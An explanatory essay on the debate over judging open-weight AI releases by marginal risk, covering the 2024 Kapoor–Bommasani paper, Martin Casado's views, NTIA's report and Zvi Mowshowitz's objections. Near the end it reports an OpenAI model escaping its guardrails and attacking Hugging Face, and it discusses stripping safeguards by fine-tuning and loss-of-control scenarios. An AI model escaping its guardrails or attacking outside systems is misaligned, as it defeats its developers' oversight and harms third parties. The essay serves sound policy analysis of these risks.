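# Zvi Mowshowitz's objections to judging open-weight AI releases by marginal risk

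## What the 2024 paper means by marginal risk

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. People can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor what they do and withdraw their access. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether developers should release the weights of powerful models, because a release that helps a university laboratory also reaches people who want to do harm.

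One way to judge an open-weight release is by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, turned this idea into a method for assessing misuse. Their 23 co-authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, companies that release or host open-weight models. The venture investor Martin Casado has made a related demand about AI regulation in general. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has attacked the standard, holding that nobody can make open weights safe for sufficiently capable models.

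### The consultation on open weights

The paper appeared during a US government inquiry. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4.6 of the order, available on GovInfo, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. It counts as dual-use if it performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or if users could easily modify it to do so.

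The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation. NTIA opened it on February 21, 2024 with a notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, asking how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information resources. NTIA also cited *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues had already called marginal risk "the critical question". Nine of the brief's ten authors went on to write the 2024 paper, which came out on February 27.

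NTIA counted 332 written comments and, in its subsequent report, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).

### Five properties of open models

Bommasani and colleagues set out seven levels of release, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models with public weights, data and code. The 2024 paper divides these levels into two groups, calling a model open if its weights are widely available and closed otherwise. It acknowledges that this is "reductive", but divides them this way because a developer who publishes weights gives up exclusive control over what happens to the model.

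Kapoor and colleagues then name five properties that distinguish open models:

- Broader access. Developers can restrict who downloads a model, but they struggle to enforce the restriction. In March 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA weights to researchers who accepted a license, and the weights quickly leaked.
- Greater customizability. Users can compress a model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own. They can also fine-tune away the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.
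- Local use. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own hardware and need not send confidential records to the developer.
- Irreversible release. The developer can stop further downloads, but has no way to recall copies, and users can pass them on.
- Weak monitoring. By default the developer sees nothing of how people use the model. Cloud companies that host a known model could cooperate in some monitoring, which is no help when people run it at home.

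The 2024 paper attributes the benefits of open models mainly to access, customizability and local use. People outside a few companies get to decide what a model may do. Businesses can build on private data. Scientists can study a model's internals and repeat each other's experiments on a version that no company will retire. Outside auditors can examine the model, and markets for AI applications depend less on one supplier. The paper qualifies most of these benefits. For instance, some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and open models do little about concentration among AI chip makers. The worries about misuse arise mostly because developers can't monitor an open model or take it back.

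### The framework

The definition of marginal risk amounts to a subtraction:

marginal risk = (risk with the release) − (risk without the release)

Suppose criminals would carry out 1,000 successful email scams a month without a certain open model and 1,010 with it. The marginal risk of releasing the model is ten scams a month. The other thousand would happen anyway, so they do not count against the release. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

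The marginal risk of an open model depends on the baseline, meaning what the world is assumed to be like without it. Kapoor and colleagues ask for a comparison with existing technology, such as web search, and for one with closed models. They also allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and do not rank them. If an open model helps a scammer exactly as much as a closed model already on the market, and far more than a search engine, it adds no risk compared with the closed model but a good deal compared with the search engine. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against treating closed models as safe by default, because users can get around their safeguards too.

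To estimate the difference for a particular misuse vector (one route by which people could do harm with a model, such as phishing), the authors adapt threat modeling, a standard practice in computer security. Their framework has six steps:

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse vector, describes how the attack would work, and says who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency are different threats.
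2. Existing risk. How much of this harm already happens without open models?
3. Existing defenses. These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Here the analyst asks whether open models merely duplicate something already available (biological facts that are on Wikipedia), run into defenses that already work (filters that catch phishing emails whoever wrote them), or make possible something new.
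5. Ease of defending against the new risk. Defenders will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models, and the analyst should anticipate how.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion takes for granted, for example about how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run, or how quickly attackers will adopt them.

The steps trace how a harm happens from start to finish, and the model often plays only a small part. In the 2023 brief, Bommasani and colleagues argued that a spear-phishing email, one tailored to its victim, is dangerous mainly because of the malware that comes with it, and that propagandists find it harder to spread disinformation than to write it. On this view, the best place to intervene may be the email filter or the social media platform. In the fifth step, the analyst compares the risk before the release with the risk after defenders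 have responded, so an analyst who expects a quick and competent response will estimate a lower marginal risk.

### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues apply all six steps to two misuse vectors and reach opposite results. One is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The threat comes from individual hackers, small groups and states. There is existing risk because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must deal with all of them, and sophisticated attackers have long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Existing defenses include layered security, bounties for people who report flaws, and defenders' use of the same detection tools.

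The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Comparing open models with closed ones also gave little evidence of marginal risk. When the authors showed ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 the same piece of code with a known flaw, both found it. The developer of a closed model can watch for such requests but cannot easily tell a criminal from a security engineer, since both ask the same question.

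Defending against the new risk looked feasible. Researchers had used language models to extend the reach of an existing fuzzer, and Google had added them to a malware detection service. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The authors conclude that the marginal risk was low at the time. In their sixth step, they state the assumptions behind this conclusion, which are that defenders will keep their lead in access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. The conclusion depends heavily on that last assumption. Because the authors were judging the models of early 2024, it does not extend to much stronger ones unless someone checks the assumption again.

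The other case is non-consensual intimate imagery, specifically sexual images made by altering pictures of a real person. People have long used Photoshop for this, and one Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women before open image models existed. Open models added the ability to fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shared the fine-tuned model, people with no particular skill could use it. Users of open models also easily circumvented safeguards that closed developers could enforce. There were documented victims. Defense looked hard, because many of the models run on a phone or a laptop and nobody can recall them. The paper calls this marginal risk "considerable".

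Under this framework, marginal risk depends on how much easier, cheaper or more targeted a model makes the harm, so a model can add risk even if an older tool already exists. Where the marginal risk is considerable, these authors still do not favor restricting weights in general. They think cracking down on models tailored for abuse, and on the distribution of the images, is feasible and warranted. The 2023 brief adds that licensing models trained with very large amounts of computing power would miss the image generators that cause this harm, because those take far less to train.

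### Scores for earlier studies

The authors also used the six steps to grade earlier research. They identified seven misuse vectors and chose one study for each, then marked every step as clearly addressed, partly addressed or absent. On evidence of marginal risk, four of the seven studies offered none:

- Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing did not examine whether open models help attackers get past the protections in email services and operating systems.
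- Seger and colleagues, writing in 2023 on cybersecurity, cited no incident in which an open model had helped to create malware, and made no comparison with the internet or with closed models.
- Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that models cut the cost of writing propaganda, but left open whether the propaganda works and what it costs to distribute.
- Gopal and colleagues, in their 2023 study of bioweapons, did not compare what a model told users with what they could find online.

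Ovadya and Whittlestone's work on voice-cloning scams and Lakatos's work on intimate imagery supplied partial evidence. Only the 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues satisfied every step. They found that under 1 percent of the material on forums where offenders trade it was photorealistic and computer-generated, traced most of the computer-generated material to the open Stable Diffusion models, and reviewed the available defenses and their weaknesses.

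Kapoor and colleagues write that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it does not show, on its own, that open models increase the risk to society. They think the gaps explain why the debate had been so heated, since researchers had examined different steps under different assumptions and then argued as if they were discussing the same thing. In the blog post that announced the paper, they called the bioweapons study "a cautionary tale", because its researchers had advised against the spread of model weights but had not made the comparison with the internet.

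Seven studies are a small sample, and they were not required to compare open models with anything, so some of the low scores went to studies designed to answer a different question. The scores support the claim that evidence about marginal risk was missing, but they are not evidence that the marginal risk is small, and the paper does not claim they are.

### What the paper claims and what it leaves out

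The paper's central finding is that research up to early 2024 was not enough to characterize the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. The authors judge the risk low for automated vulnerability detection and considerable for intimate imagery. They do not conclude that open models are safe, or that their marginal risk is low in general.

The paper leaves out loss of control, mentioning it only in a footnote about "speculative AI takeover scenarios, which we do not consider here". Biden's order was broader. Its definition of a dual-use model gave three examples of danger, which were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful automated cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. The paper's framework covers the first two dangers but not the third. It also excludes accidents, because it defines marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse only. The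 authors do discuss the danger that many applications built on one model will all fail together, but they count it as a point in favor of openness, because openness increases variety.

The paper's position on much more capable future models is less clear. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as models improve, and they offer their framework for assessing later releases. The blog post warns that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks won't emerge later. But Kapoor and colleagues do not assess any future system or name a level of capability at which a developer should withhold weights. They also concede that the framework cannot deal with "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has any prior understanding of.

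The marginal risk framework, in the authors' words, "is not a complete framework for making release decisions". It has no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefits, and it does not account for what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed.

The authors give marginal risk a larger role in their advice to policymakers. They say governments should fund research into the risks, and can consider further interventions once there is less uncertainty about a misuse vector and "if the marginal risks are shown to be significant enough". They also say that rules that weigh heavily on open developers need "sufficient justification". This leaves the burden of proof with those who want restrictions, although the authors stress that a developer cannot undo a release.

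## Martin Casado's case for regulating only on proven marginal risk

Martin Casado goes further than the 2024 paper, arguing that governments should leave AI development alone until someone has shown what is new about its risks. Casado is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he leads the infrastructure team. His background is in computer networking and security, and at Stanford he helped teach a course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense. a16z invests in AI companies and profited from the sales of the coding tool Cursor and the AI company OpenRouter, which Dotan (2026) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado*.

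### The argument

Casado gave the fullest version of his case on a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* on January 20, 2026, with Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy. They start from the claim that AI is software, and that governments have spent decades learning to regulate software by regulating what people do with it. Ramaswamy gives the example of malware. He says that in the United States it is a crime to send malware out to compromise other people's computers but not to write it, because security testers write much the same code as criminals. Laws against discriminatory hiring and unfair lending also apply when someone uses an AI model to break them.

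Casado therefore argues that new rules should address new risks. His precedent is the early internet. The Morris worm knocked out computers, and countries that relied heavily on networks became more vulnerable than others. People could point to these changes, and governments adjusted their policies without stopping work on the internet. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an August 2024 podcast, Casado told Sriram Krishnan that the bar for AI is whether it "changes what you can do relative to software connected to a network". He said nobody had shown that it did.

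Casado also thinks lawmakers who don't understand the marginal risk will write bad rules. A rule on development has to describe the systems it covers, but he points out that AI has no settled definition. Such a rule may miss the dangerous systems or hinder the people who defend against them.

Casado also argues that proposed rules do damage even before they pass. He says uncertainty about future rules leads US companies to keep their strong models closed, so students, academics and startups build on Chinese open models. He estimates that about 80 percent of the startups that pitch to him and use an open model use a Chinese one. He also blames copyright lawsuits, and says that the runner-up in a technology often gives its product away while the leader sells. His figures are an investor's impressions, and they don't show how many releases regulation has prevented. But if a rule is known to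 do damage and nobody can say what harm it would prevent, there is a reasonable case for waiting.

Casado's argument depends on his expectation that AI will not change the nature of computers or software. He explained this view on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, by comparing language models to self-driving cars, which impressed everyone early and then needed twenty years and about $100 billion to deal with rare situations. The host, Nathan Labenz, concluded that their different expectations of AI underlay any disagreement about policy. Someone who expects AI to differ sharply from earlier software has less reason to trust rules written for that software.

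### From the Senate to SB 1047

Casado defended open models before he spoke of marginal risk. On December 6, 2023, he submitted a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings with outside experts. The statement does not use the term "marginal risk". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) argued that prohibiting open-source AI would make software less secure, hand the technology to a few large corporations, shut out academics who cannot afford to train their own models, and help China. He argued that open code is more secure because thousands of people inspect it and find its flaws. That argument works less well for weights, which nobody can read line by line. Casado also wrote that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how models reason, but it had not.

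Marginal risk became central to Casado's case in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener had proposed to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models. Casado summarized the bill for Krishnan, then a colleague at a16z, while legislators were still changing the text. As he described it, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would report their safety measures to a state agency, and would be liable for a catastrophe if they had not followed best practices. The threshold was $10 million for people fine-tuning an open model.

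Casado argued that the bill threatened open weights because a company cannot control what strangers do with the weights it publishes, and may decide not to publish them if it is unsure of its liability. He thought the bill might stop Meta from releasing its open models, and said that Meta had already withheld models from the European Union because the law there was ambiguous.

He also attacked the cost threshold. With a million dollars and some classified data, he said, he could probably train something very dangerous, while a model that cost a hundred times as much might be harmless. This is a fair criticism of using cost to measure danger. He then argued that large general models are safer because they average over their training data and so cannot produce anything novel, such as a new neurotoxin. That claim now looks wrong, since general-purpose models produce original research.

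When asked what he would do instead, Casado said he would fund research into marginal risk. If the research came too slowly, he would start regulating applications such as deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and the exposure of personal data.

Experts were divided. Casado cited Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes AI safety seriously, and said she considers marginal risk an open research question. The AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported it. No major AI company was backing it in mid-August, according to The Nation (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

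Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, reported on a joint appearance by Casado and Song that December. Casado said developer liability was "maybe" worth having for AI but would break with 30 to 40 years of policy. Song called for research into the risks, more transparency about how companies design and develop models, and better monitoring after release. Her proposals give governments more to do in the meantime than Casado's do.

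### The rule in print

Casado stated the rule in a Fortune commentary published under his name alone on December 14, 2024, which a16z reposted two days later as *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He argued that the danger had been exaggerated, since people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He added that deepfakes had not swung the 2024 presidential election. Both examples concern past models and harms, so they are weak evidence about models stronger than those.

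The firm has kept to this position. In August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg returned to the meaning of marginal risk in *The State of American AI Policy* (2025). The video version, a16z's *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), opens with a speaker saying that departing from a 40-year-old posture takes "a pretty damn good reason". a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress to focus any new law against AI harms on marginal risk.

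On the January 2026 podcast, Casado said a conversation about regulating development would make sense if someone built a thing "you couldn't contain" and could show that it posed a risk that today's computer systems do not. He insisted that nobody had shown anything of the kind. The concession matters for open weights because a developer has no way to contain them after release. The remaining dispute is over whether a given model is dangerous enough for that to matter, and how anyone could show it in time.

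Rules on development need not be as hard on open models as Casado fears. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness &amp; Safety*, agrees with part of his complaint, since many safety proposals assume that one company controls a product from start to finish, which is often not true of open-source projects. But Slater reports that in recent California debates, lawmakers changed the bills after open-source developers pointed out such mismatches, and did so without giving up their safety goals.

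### What Casado means by marginal risk

In the Fortune commentary, Casado says that "a number of the top AI academics" have already proposed the marginal risk approach, but he names neither the academics nor a paper. On the podcasts he credits Song, but not Kapoor or Bommasani. By then the term was in wide use. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology all ask for an analysis of marginal risk in comments quoted in *Background*, a chapter of NTIA's report on open weights. The software trade group BSA had proposed something close to Casado's rule, that government consider specific policies for open models only as it comes to understand their marginal risk better. Casado shares the paper's vocabulary, but his words don't establish that he took it from there.

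Casado also uses the term differently from Kapoor and colleagues, who treat marginal risk as an amount. His commentary defines it as "a new class of risk" that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy". Ten extra scams a month would be a marginal risk to Kapoor and colleagues, but not to Casado, because scams are an old kind of crime. His definition also assumes that policy must change, because a risk can't be shown to be marginal until existing policy has been shown to be unable to cope with it.

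Casado also uses a different baseline, comparing AI as a whole with earlier computer systems rather than open models with closed ones. A dangerous new ability that open and closed models share would therefore count as marginal risk under his standard, so his is not always the more lenient of the two.

### The burden of proof

The larger difference is that Casado says what to do when evidence is lacking, and the framework in the 2024 paper does not. An analyst who works through the framework's six steps ends up with either an estimate of the added risk or a finding that the evidence is too thin for one. In the second case, Casado's rule is to leave development unregulated. Kapoor and colleagues lean the same way in their advice to policymakers, but someone could accept their method and reject that advice.

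Suppose a company wants to release the weights of a new model, and officials ask whether the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Analysts report that it gives relevant answers, but nobody has compared people who use it with people who have only a search engine, so they cannot say whether the marginal risk is large or zero.

An official who follows Casado allows the release because those who want to restrict it have not proved their case. Another official treats the model like a new drug, which its maker must show to be safe before selling it, and blocks the release because the company has not proved its case either. The two officials agree about every fact in the analysts' report but disagree about who has to supply the missing comparison, and nothing in the report can settle that.

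The choice between them depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the first official is wrong, people will have copies of a dangerous model that nobody can recall, whereas if the second is wrong, the public goes without a useful model that the company can still release later. That favors caution where the possible harm is very great. Casado's remarks about China are the best reply, because delay may also do lasting damage. He argues that if startups come to depend on Chinese models, a Chinese company could keep its best model to itself for six months before each release and stay ahead of all those startups.

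### The US government's report

NTIA faced the same choice on a national scale. It published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on July 30 of that year, a few weeks before the final votes on SB 1047. Unlike Casado, NTIA cited the 2024 paper by name. It then set three conditions that a risk or benefit must meet to count as marginal:

- It differs in size between open and closed versions of dual-use models.
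- It is greater for dual-use models than for other technology, such as search engines, and for AI models too small to meet the definition.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open models that people can already download.

These conditions are narrower than the paper's definition. *Policy Approaches* notes that people make non-consensual intimate imagery with models well below 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights), NTIA's lower limit for a dual-use model. The second condition would therefore exclude much of the harm in the paper's own example of considerable marginal risk. NTIA included the third condition because a restriction works best on weights that nobody has released yet. It warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

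NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It considered three options: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It said a ban would cut off much of the research that could supply the missing evidence, and the risks would persist if other countries kept releasing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. But NTIA also said that leaving everything to the market would limit the government's ability to understand and prepare for new dangers.

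NTIA therefore recommended monitoring, with no restrictions on the models then available. It wanted the government to pick specific risks, choose warning signs for each, and set thresholds at which officials would consider stepping in. The government could still restrict access if marginal risks came to substantially outweigh marginal benefits. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do most of this.

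The plan relies on closed models as an early warning, because their abilities tend to reach open models later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". It advised the government to measure the delay and, where it has the authority, to require audits of the most advanced closed models. That requirement would place a duty on developers, which puts NTIA closer to the reporting provisions of SB 1047 than to Casado's rule. If the delay is short, officials have little time to act on what an audit finds. NTIA acknowledged that, without better research and monitoring, the government might get evidence strong enough to justify restricting weights only after models with the dangerous abilities have been released.

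## Mowshowitz's objections and the authors' replies

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter on AI with a recurring section against open weights. In *AI #55* (March 2024), the section's heading was "Open Model Weights are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This". By *AI #179 Part 2* (July 2026), the heading covered only "Open Weights Frontier Models", where frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time.

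The argument under the 2026 heading mentions neither the 2024 paper nor Casado. Mowshowitz came closer to the marginal risk standard in August 2025, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, where he accepted part of it. Most of the objections below follow from his general argument and are not replies to Kapoor and colleagues, and some come from other writers. Kapoor and his co-authors do not appear to have answered Mowshowitz directly. Their replies below come from exchanges with readers of the blog post announcing the paper and from a later essay by two of them.

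### The case against open weights

Mowshowitz starts from the fact that anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards. In 2025 he complained that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek released open models without visibly asking whether their safety work would survive two days of attempts to undo it.

Releasing a model's weights also can't be undone. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Mowshowitz points out that nobody can shut down an open model, so the bill excludes them.

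Mowshowitz also doubts that society can defend itself once anyone can run a highly capable AI without restrictions. He thinks that strengthening defenses against particular dangers stops working past some level of capability, because people prepare only for the few dangers they have thought of. He expects that either humans will then lose control to the AIs, or whoever still holds power will keep it through mass surveillance or something more authoritarian. He therefore believes that withholding the weights would leave people freer, contrary to the usual argument that open weights increase freedom.

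Mowshowitz's short-term worry is hacking. In July 2026 he predicted that open models would probably match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models within a year. The world would then have to fix enough software flaws in time or live with the damage.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone can expect very powerful AI and still support open weights up to some level of capability, either absolute or relative to the best closed models. He admits that the minimum absolute level at which release becomes unsafe "has proven higher than I expected". In May 2024 he took an interest in Sophon, a method Chinese researchers had proposed for training a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily teach it certain abilities. He did not expect it to solve the problem, but thought that if it worked on useful models, developers might be able to release more capable ones safely.

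For models too dangerous to publish, Mowshowitz suggests giving outside researchers access to the internals without putting the weights online, an idea he credits most recently to Neil Chowdhury. He warns that the weights could still leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did. This access would preserve much of the scientific benefit that Kapoor and colleagues see in open models, but it would not let a hospital run a model on its own hardware.

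### What closed models' safeguards are worth

The ease of removing safeguards matters only to the extent that safeguards work on closed models. When readers of the blog post argued that closed models are plainly safer, the authors answered by citing phishing. A phishing email may contain nothing suspicious except a link or an attachment, which the model never sees. A closed model that refused to write any persuasive email would block marketers along with criminals. The authors said they had once assumed that closed models would be easier to safeguard, but changed their minds after looking into it.

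One reader replied that a closed service includes more than the model. The company knows who is logged in, sees all of a user's requests together, and can compare that user with others. Another pointed out that developers could at least detect large-scale misuse afterwards, and cited OpenAI's action against hackers linked to foreign states. Developers can't do either kind of monitoring when a criminal runs an open model on their own computer.

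The readers' point limits how far the authors' example applies. A closed model will probably answer a single innocent-looking request, so an open model adds little risk in that case. But someone who needs hundreds of requests over several weeks gives the company more to notice. Openness therefore adds more risk for long, complicated projects than for single emails, and Mowshowitz is mainly worried about models capable enough to help with such projects.

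### Present evidence and future models

Evidence about marginal risk has to come from existing models. Casado relied on such evidence in a Fortune (2024) commentary, writing that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". Mowshowitz thinks most supporters of open weights assume, usually without admitting it, that AI will not become much more capable than it is now.

A reader of the blog post had raised a similar objection, urging the authors to consider what state-linked hackers could do once AI agents were able to work inside computer systems. The reader called it naive to say that the risk was low. The authors replied that a marginal risk is not necessarily low, and agreed that people should assess it proactively.

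That clears up a misunderstanding but leaves open how to assess a model that does not exist yet. The analyst must state assumptions about future progress, but the framework offers no way to tell whether they are right. The authors warn against applying an old estimate to a new model, so the objection does more to weaken Casado's argument, which relies on AI's past record.

The authors also wrote that powerful tools need not favor criminals, since fuzzers have mainly helped defenders. They added that getting the same result with open models would take investment. When Nvidia and other American companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in 2026 to build tools for defenders, Mowshowitz called it a good idea.

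But the comparison with fuzzers has a weakness, because a fuzzer only finds a flaw and a skilled person must turn it into an attack, whereas a capable AI agent may be able to do both. Defenders still have to write a fix and get everyone to install it.

### Waiting for proof

If a developer cannot recall a model, proof from actual victims comes too late to prevent its release. Mowshowitz thinks people will probably cause smaller disasters with AI before humans lose control of it, which would give governments a chance to react. But he fears governments will do little until something catastrophic happens or people get badly hurt.

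He also argues that a law cannot both guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. He made this point about the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill that some people accused of threatening open models. He had not yet read the bill, so he was responding to its critics' demands rather than to its text.

By July 2026, Mowshowitz thought events had partly proved the danger, because an OpenAI model had escaped its guardrails and attacked Hugging Face. Most opponents of regulation kept making the same arguments, so he concluded that lack of proof had never been their main reason for opposing it. He does not name Casado, who has at least said what evidence would change his mind.

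The incident is also poor evidence about open weights. The attack showed that an AI system can do damage its developer did not intend, but the model belonged to OpenAI, which had not published it and could deactivate it.

The objection is weaker against the 2024 paper than against a policy of waiting for disasters, because Kapoor and colleagues do not require people to have already been harmed. Researchers can compare a model with a search engine before its release, although the framework does not require this.

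### Harms nobody has listed

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. If officials add up its estimates for the known misuse vectors, they treat the risk from unforeseen dangers as zero.

Mowshowitz made a version of this argument when he discussed Sophon. He wrote that as a system becomes more capable in general, nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. He added that blocking known dangers can make tests less informative. If testers find that a model cannot cause any of the three easiest kinds of harm, they have some reason to think it cannot cause harder ones either. But if the developer has specifically prevented the model from learning those three, testers can infer little about any others.

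Other well-known harms fall outside the framework. The largest is the loss of human control over AI, which Kapoor and colleagues deliberately leave out. Because this is Mowshowitz's main concern, an estimate of marginal risk from misuse cannot settle the argument with him.

Another objection concerns distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 showed their reasoning in full. Mowshowitz expected Chinese companies to train on that reasoning, work out OpenAI's methods, and narrow the gap with American companies. He regarded this as the main practical drawback of the release. Even ignoring the marginal risk of misuse, he wrote, OpenAI had made "a huge mistake". He acknowledged that nobody would bother to copy the models if they were not good enough.

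Whether this counts as a harm depends on one's view of competition. Kapoor and colleagues list faster innovation and less concentrated markets among the benefits of open models, and distillation contributes to both. Casado also worries about China, but he thinks the danger is that American companies release too few open models.

The authors' best answer to the problem of unlisted harms came a year after the paper, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In it, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, another of the paper's co-authors, argue that governments should focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, rather than on keeping capable AI out of most people's hands. They think limits on access are hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and that these limits concentrate power in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone.

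Resilience does not require a complete list of dangers. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a human or an AI carried it out, and whichever flaw the attacker used. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that defenders prepare only for the few dangers they think of. The argument is less convincing for a new disease that spreads before anyone has a vaccine, and resilience offers little protection against an AI that is better than its opponents at finding ways around their defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still be able to control AI, as they have controlled earlier technologies, but Mowshowitz does not. This disagreement explains more of the dispute than the definition of marginal risk does.

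### The rising baseline

Mowshowitz makes his most specific objection to the standard in his comments on gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss model card* describes two tests that OpenAI ran before the release. OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as the company could make it, then tested whether the result reached the capability level that OpenAI classes as "High", and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The first test sets an absolute limit, and the second measures marginal risk against other open models.

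Mowshowitz disliked the release but called this "the right rule" for a company that insists on publishing weights, provided that failing either test would have stopped the release. He also accepted the reasoning behind the second test, that matching a dangerous model somebody has already released does not make things much worse. He worried about companies applying the test repeatedly. OpenAI released a model that was better than its open rivals, but not by enough to fail. That model then becomes part of the baseline for the next company, which can do the same.

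Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company may release an open model if it raises the total risk by no more than 10 percent over the risk just before the release. Ten companies release models one after another, each adding exactly 10 percent. The risk after the tenth release, as a multiple of the original risk, is

1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 (ten times) = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Every release passes, yet the risk has grown to about 2.6 times its original level. If the companies had measured against the original risk, the second release would have failed, because it raises the total to 21 percent above that level.

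The example assumes nothing else changes. If each release raised the risk by a tenth and defenders then cut it by a tenth, it would end up slightly lower than it began, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. Kapoor and colleagues include defenders' responses in their framework for this reason. Whether the risk accumulates depends on how quickly defenders adapt compared with how quickly companies release better models.

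The paper allows several baselines, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst could avoid a moving baseline by comparing every new release with the world as it was in some fixed year. NTIA's definition is more vulnerable to the moving-baseline objection because its baseline includes every open model already released, although NTIA did warn against treating existing unsafe models as an excuse for new ones.

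An absolute limit like OpenAI's first test also stops the accumulation, if companies respect it. Mowshowitz recognizes that one company's restraint may achieve little when Meta and several Chinese companies will release models regardless. If OpenAI's release does not cause anyone else to go further, he writes, the marginal difference doesn't matter. He says a stricter rule, against releasing anything better than existing open models, would have to be a shared norm among companies.

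*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post by another writer, makes a broader moral objection. It compares AI companies to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous for research. The writer objects to the idea that staff at a laboratory with a 1 percent chance every month of starting a pandemic should feel responsible only for the difference they make when others are taking similar risks.

The analogy is less damaging to marginal risk than it looks. If ten other laboratories each had the same independent 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic in a month, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 9.6 percent. An eleventh laboratory would raise it to about 10.5 percent, a marginal risk of about 0.9 percentage points. Other people's recklessness reduces a release's marginal risk only when the dangers overlap, as when a criminal who could use a new open model would otherwise have used an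 equally effective older one. Misuse risks often overlap in this way, but the risk that an AI system escapes control on its own may not, because each new system is another chance for something to go wrong.

### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, technology companies published a letter supporting open weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had just shown that open models could compete with the best closed ones. Mowshowitz describes the letter as a response to a possible American ban on such models. Willison (2026) writes that almost every big name in AI signed, with one exception. The signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and a16z. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed later.

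Anthropic was the exception. According to Mowshowitz, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that banning Chinese ones in America would not address the most serious risks. He asked instead for export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Developers would release such a model only after reducing the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers.

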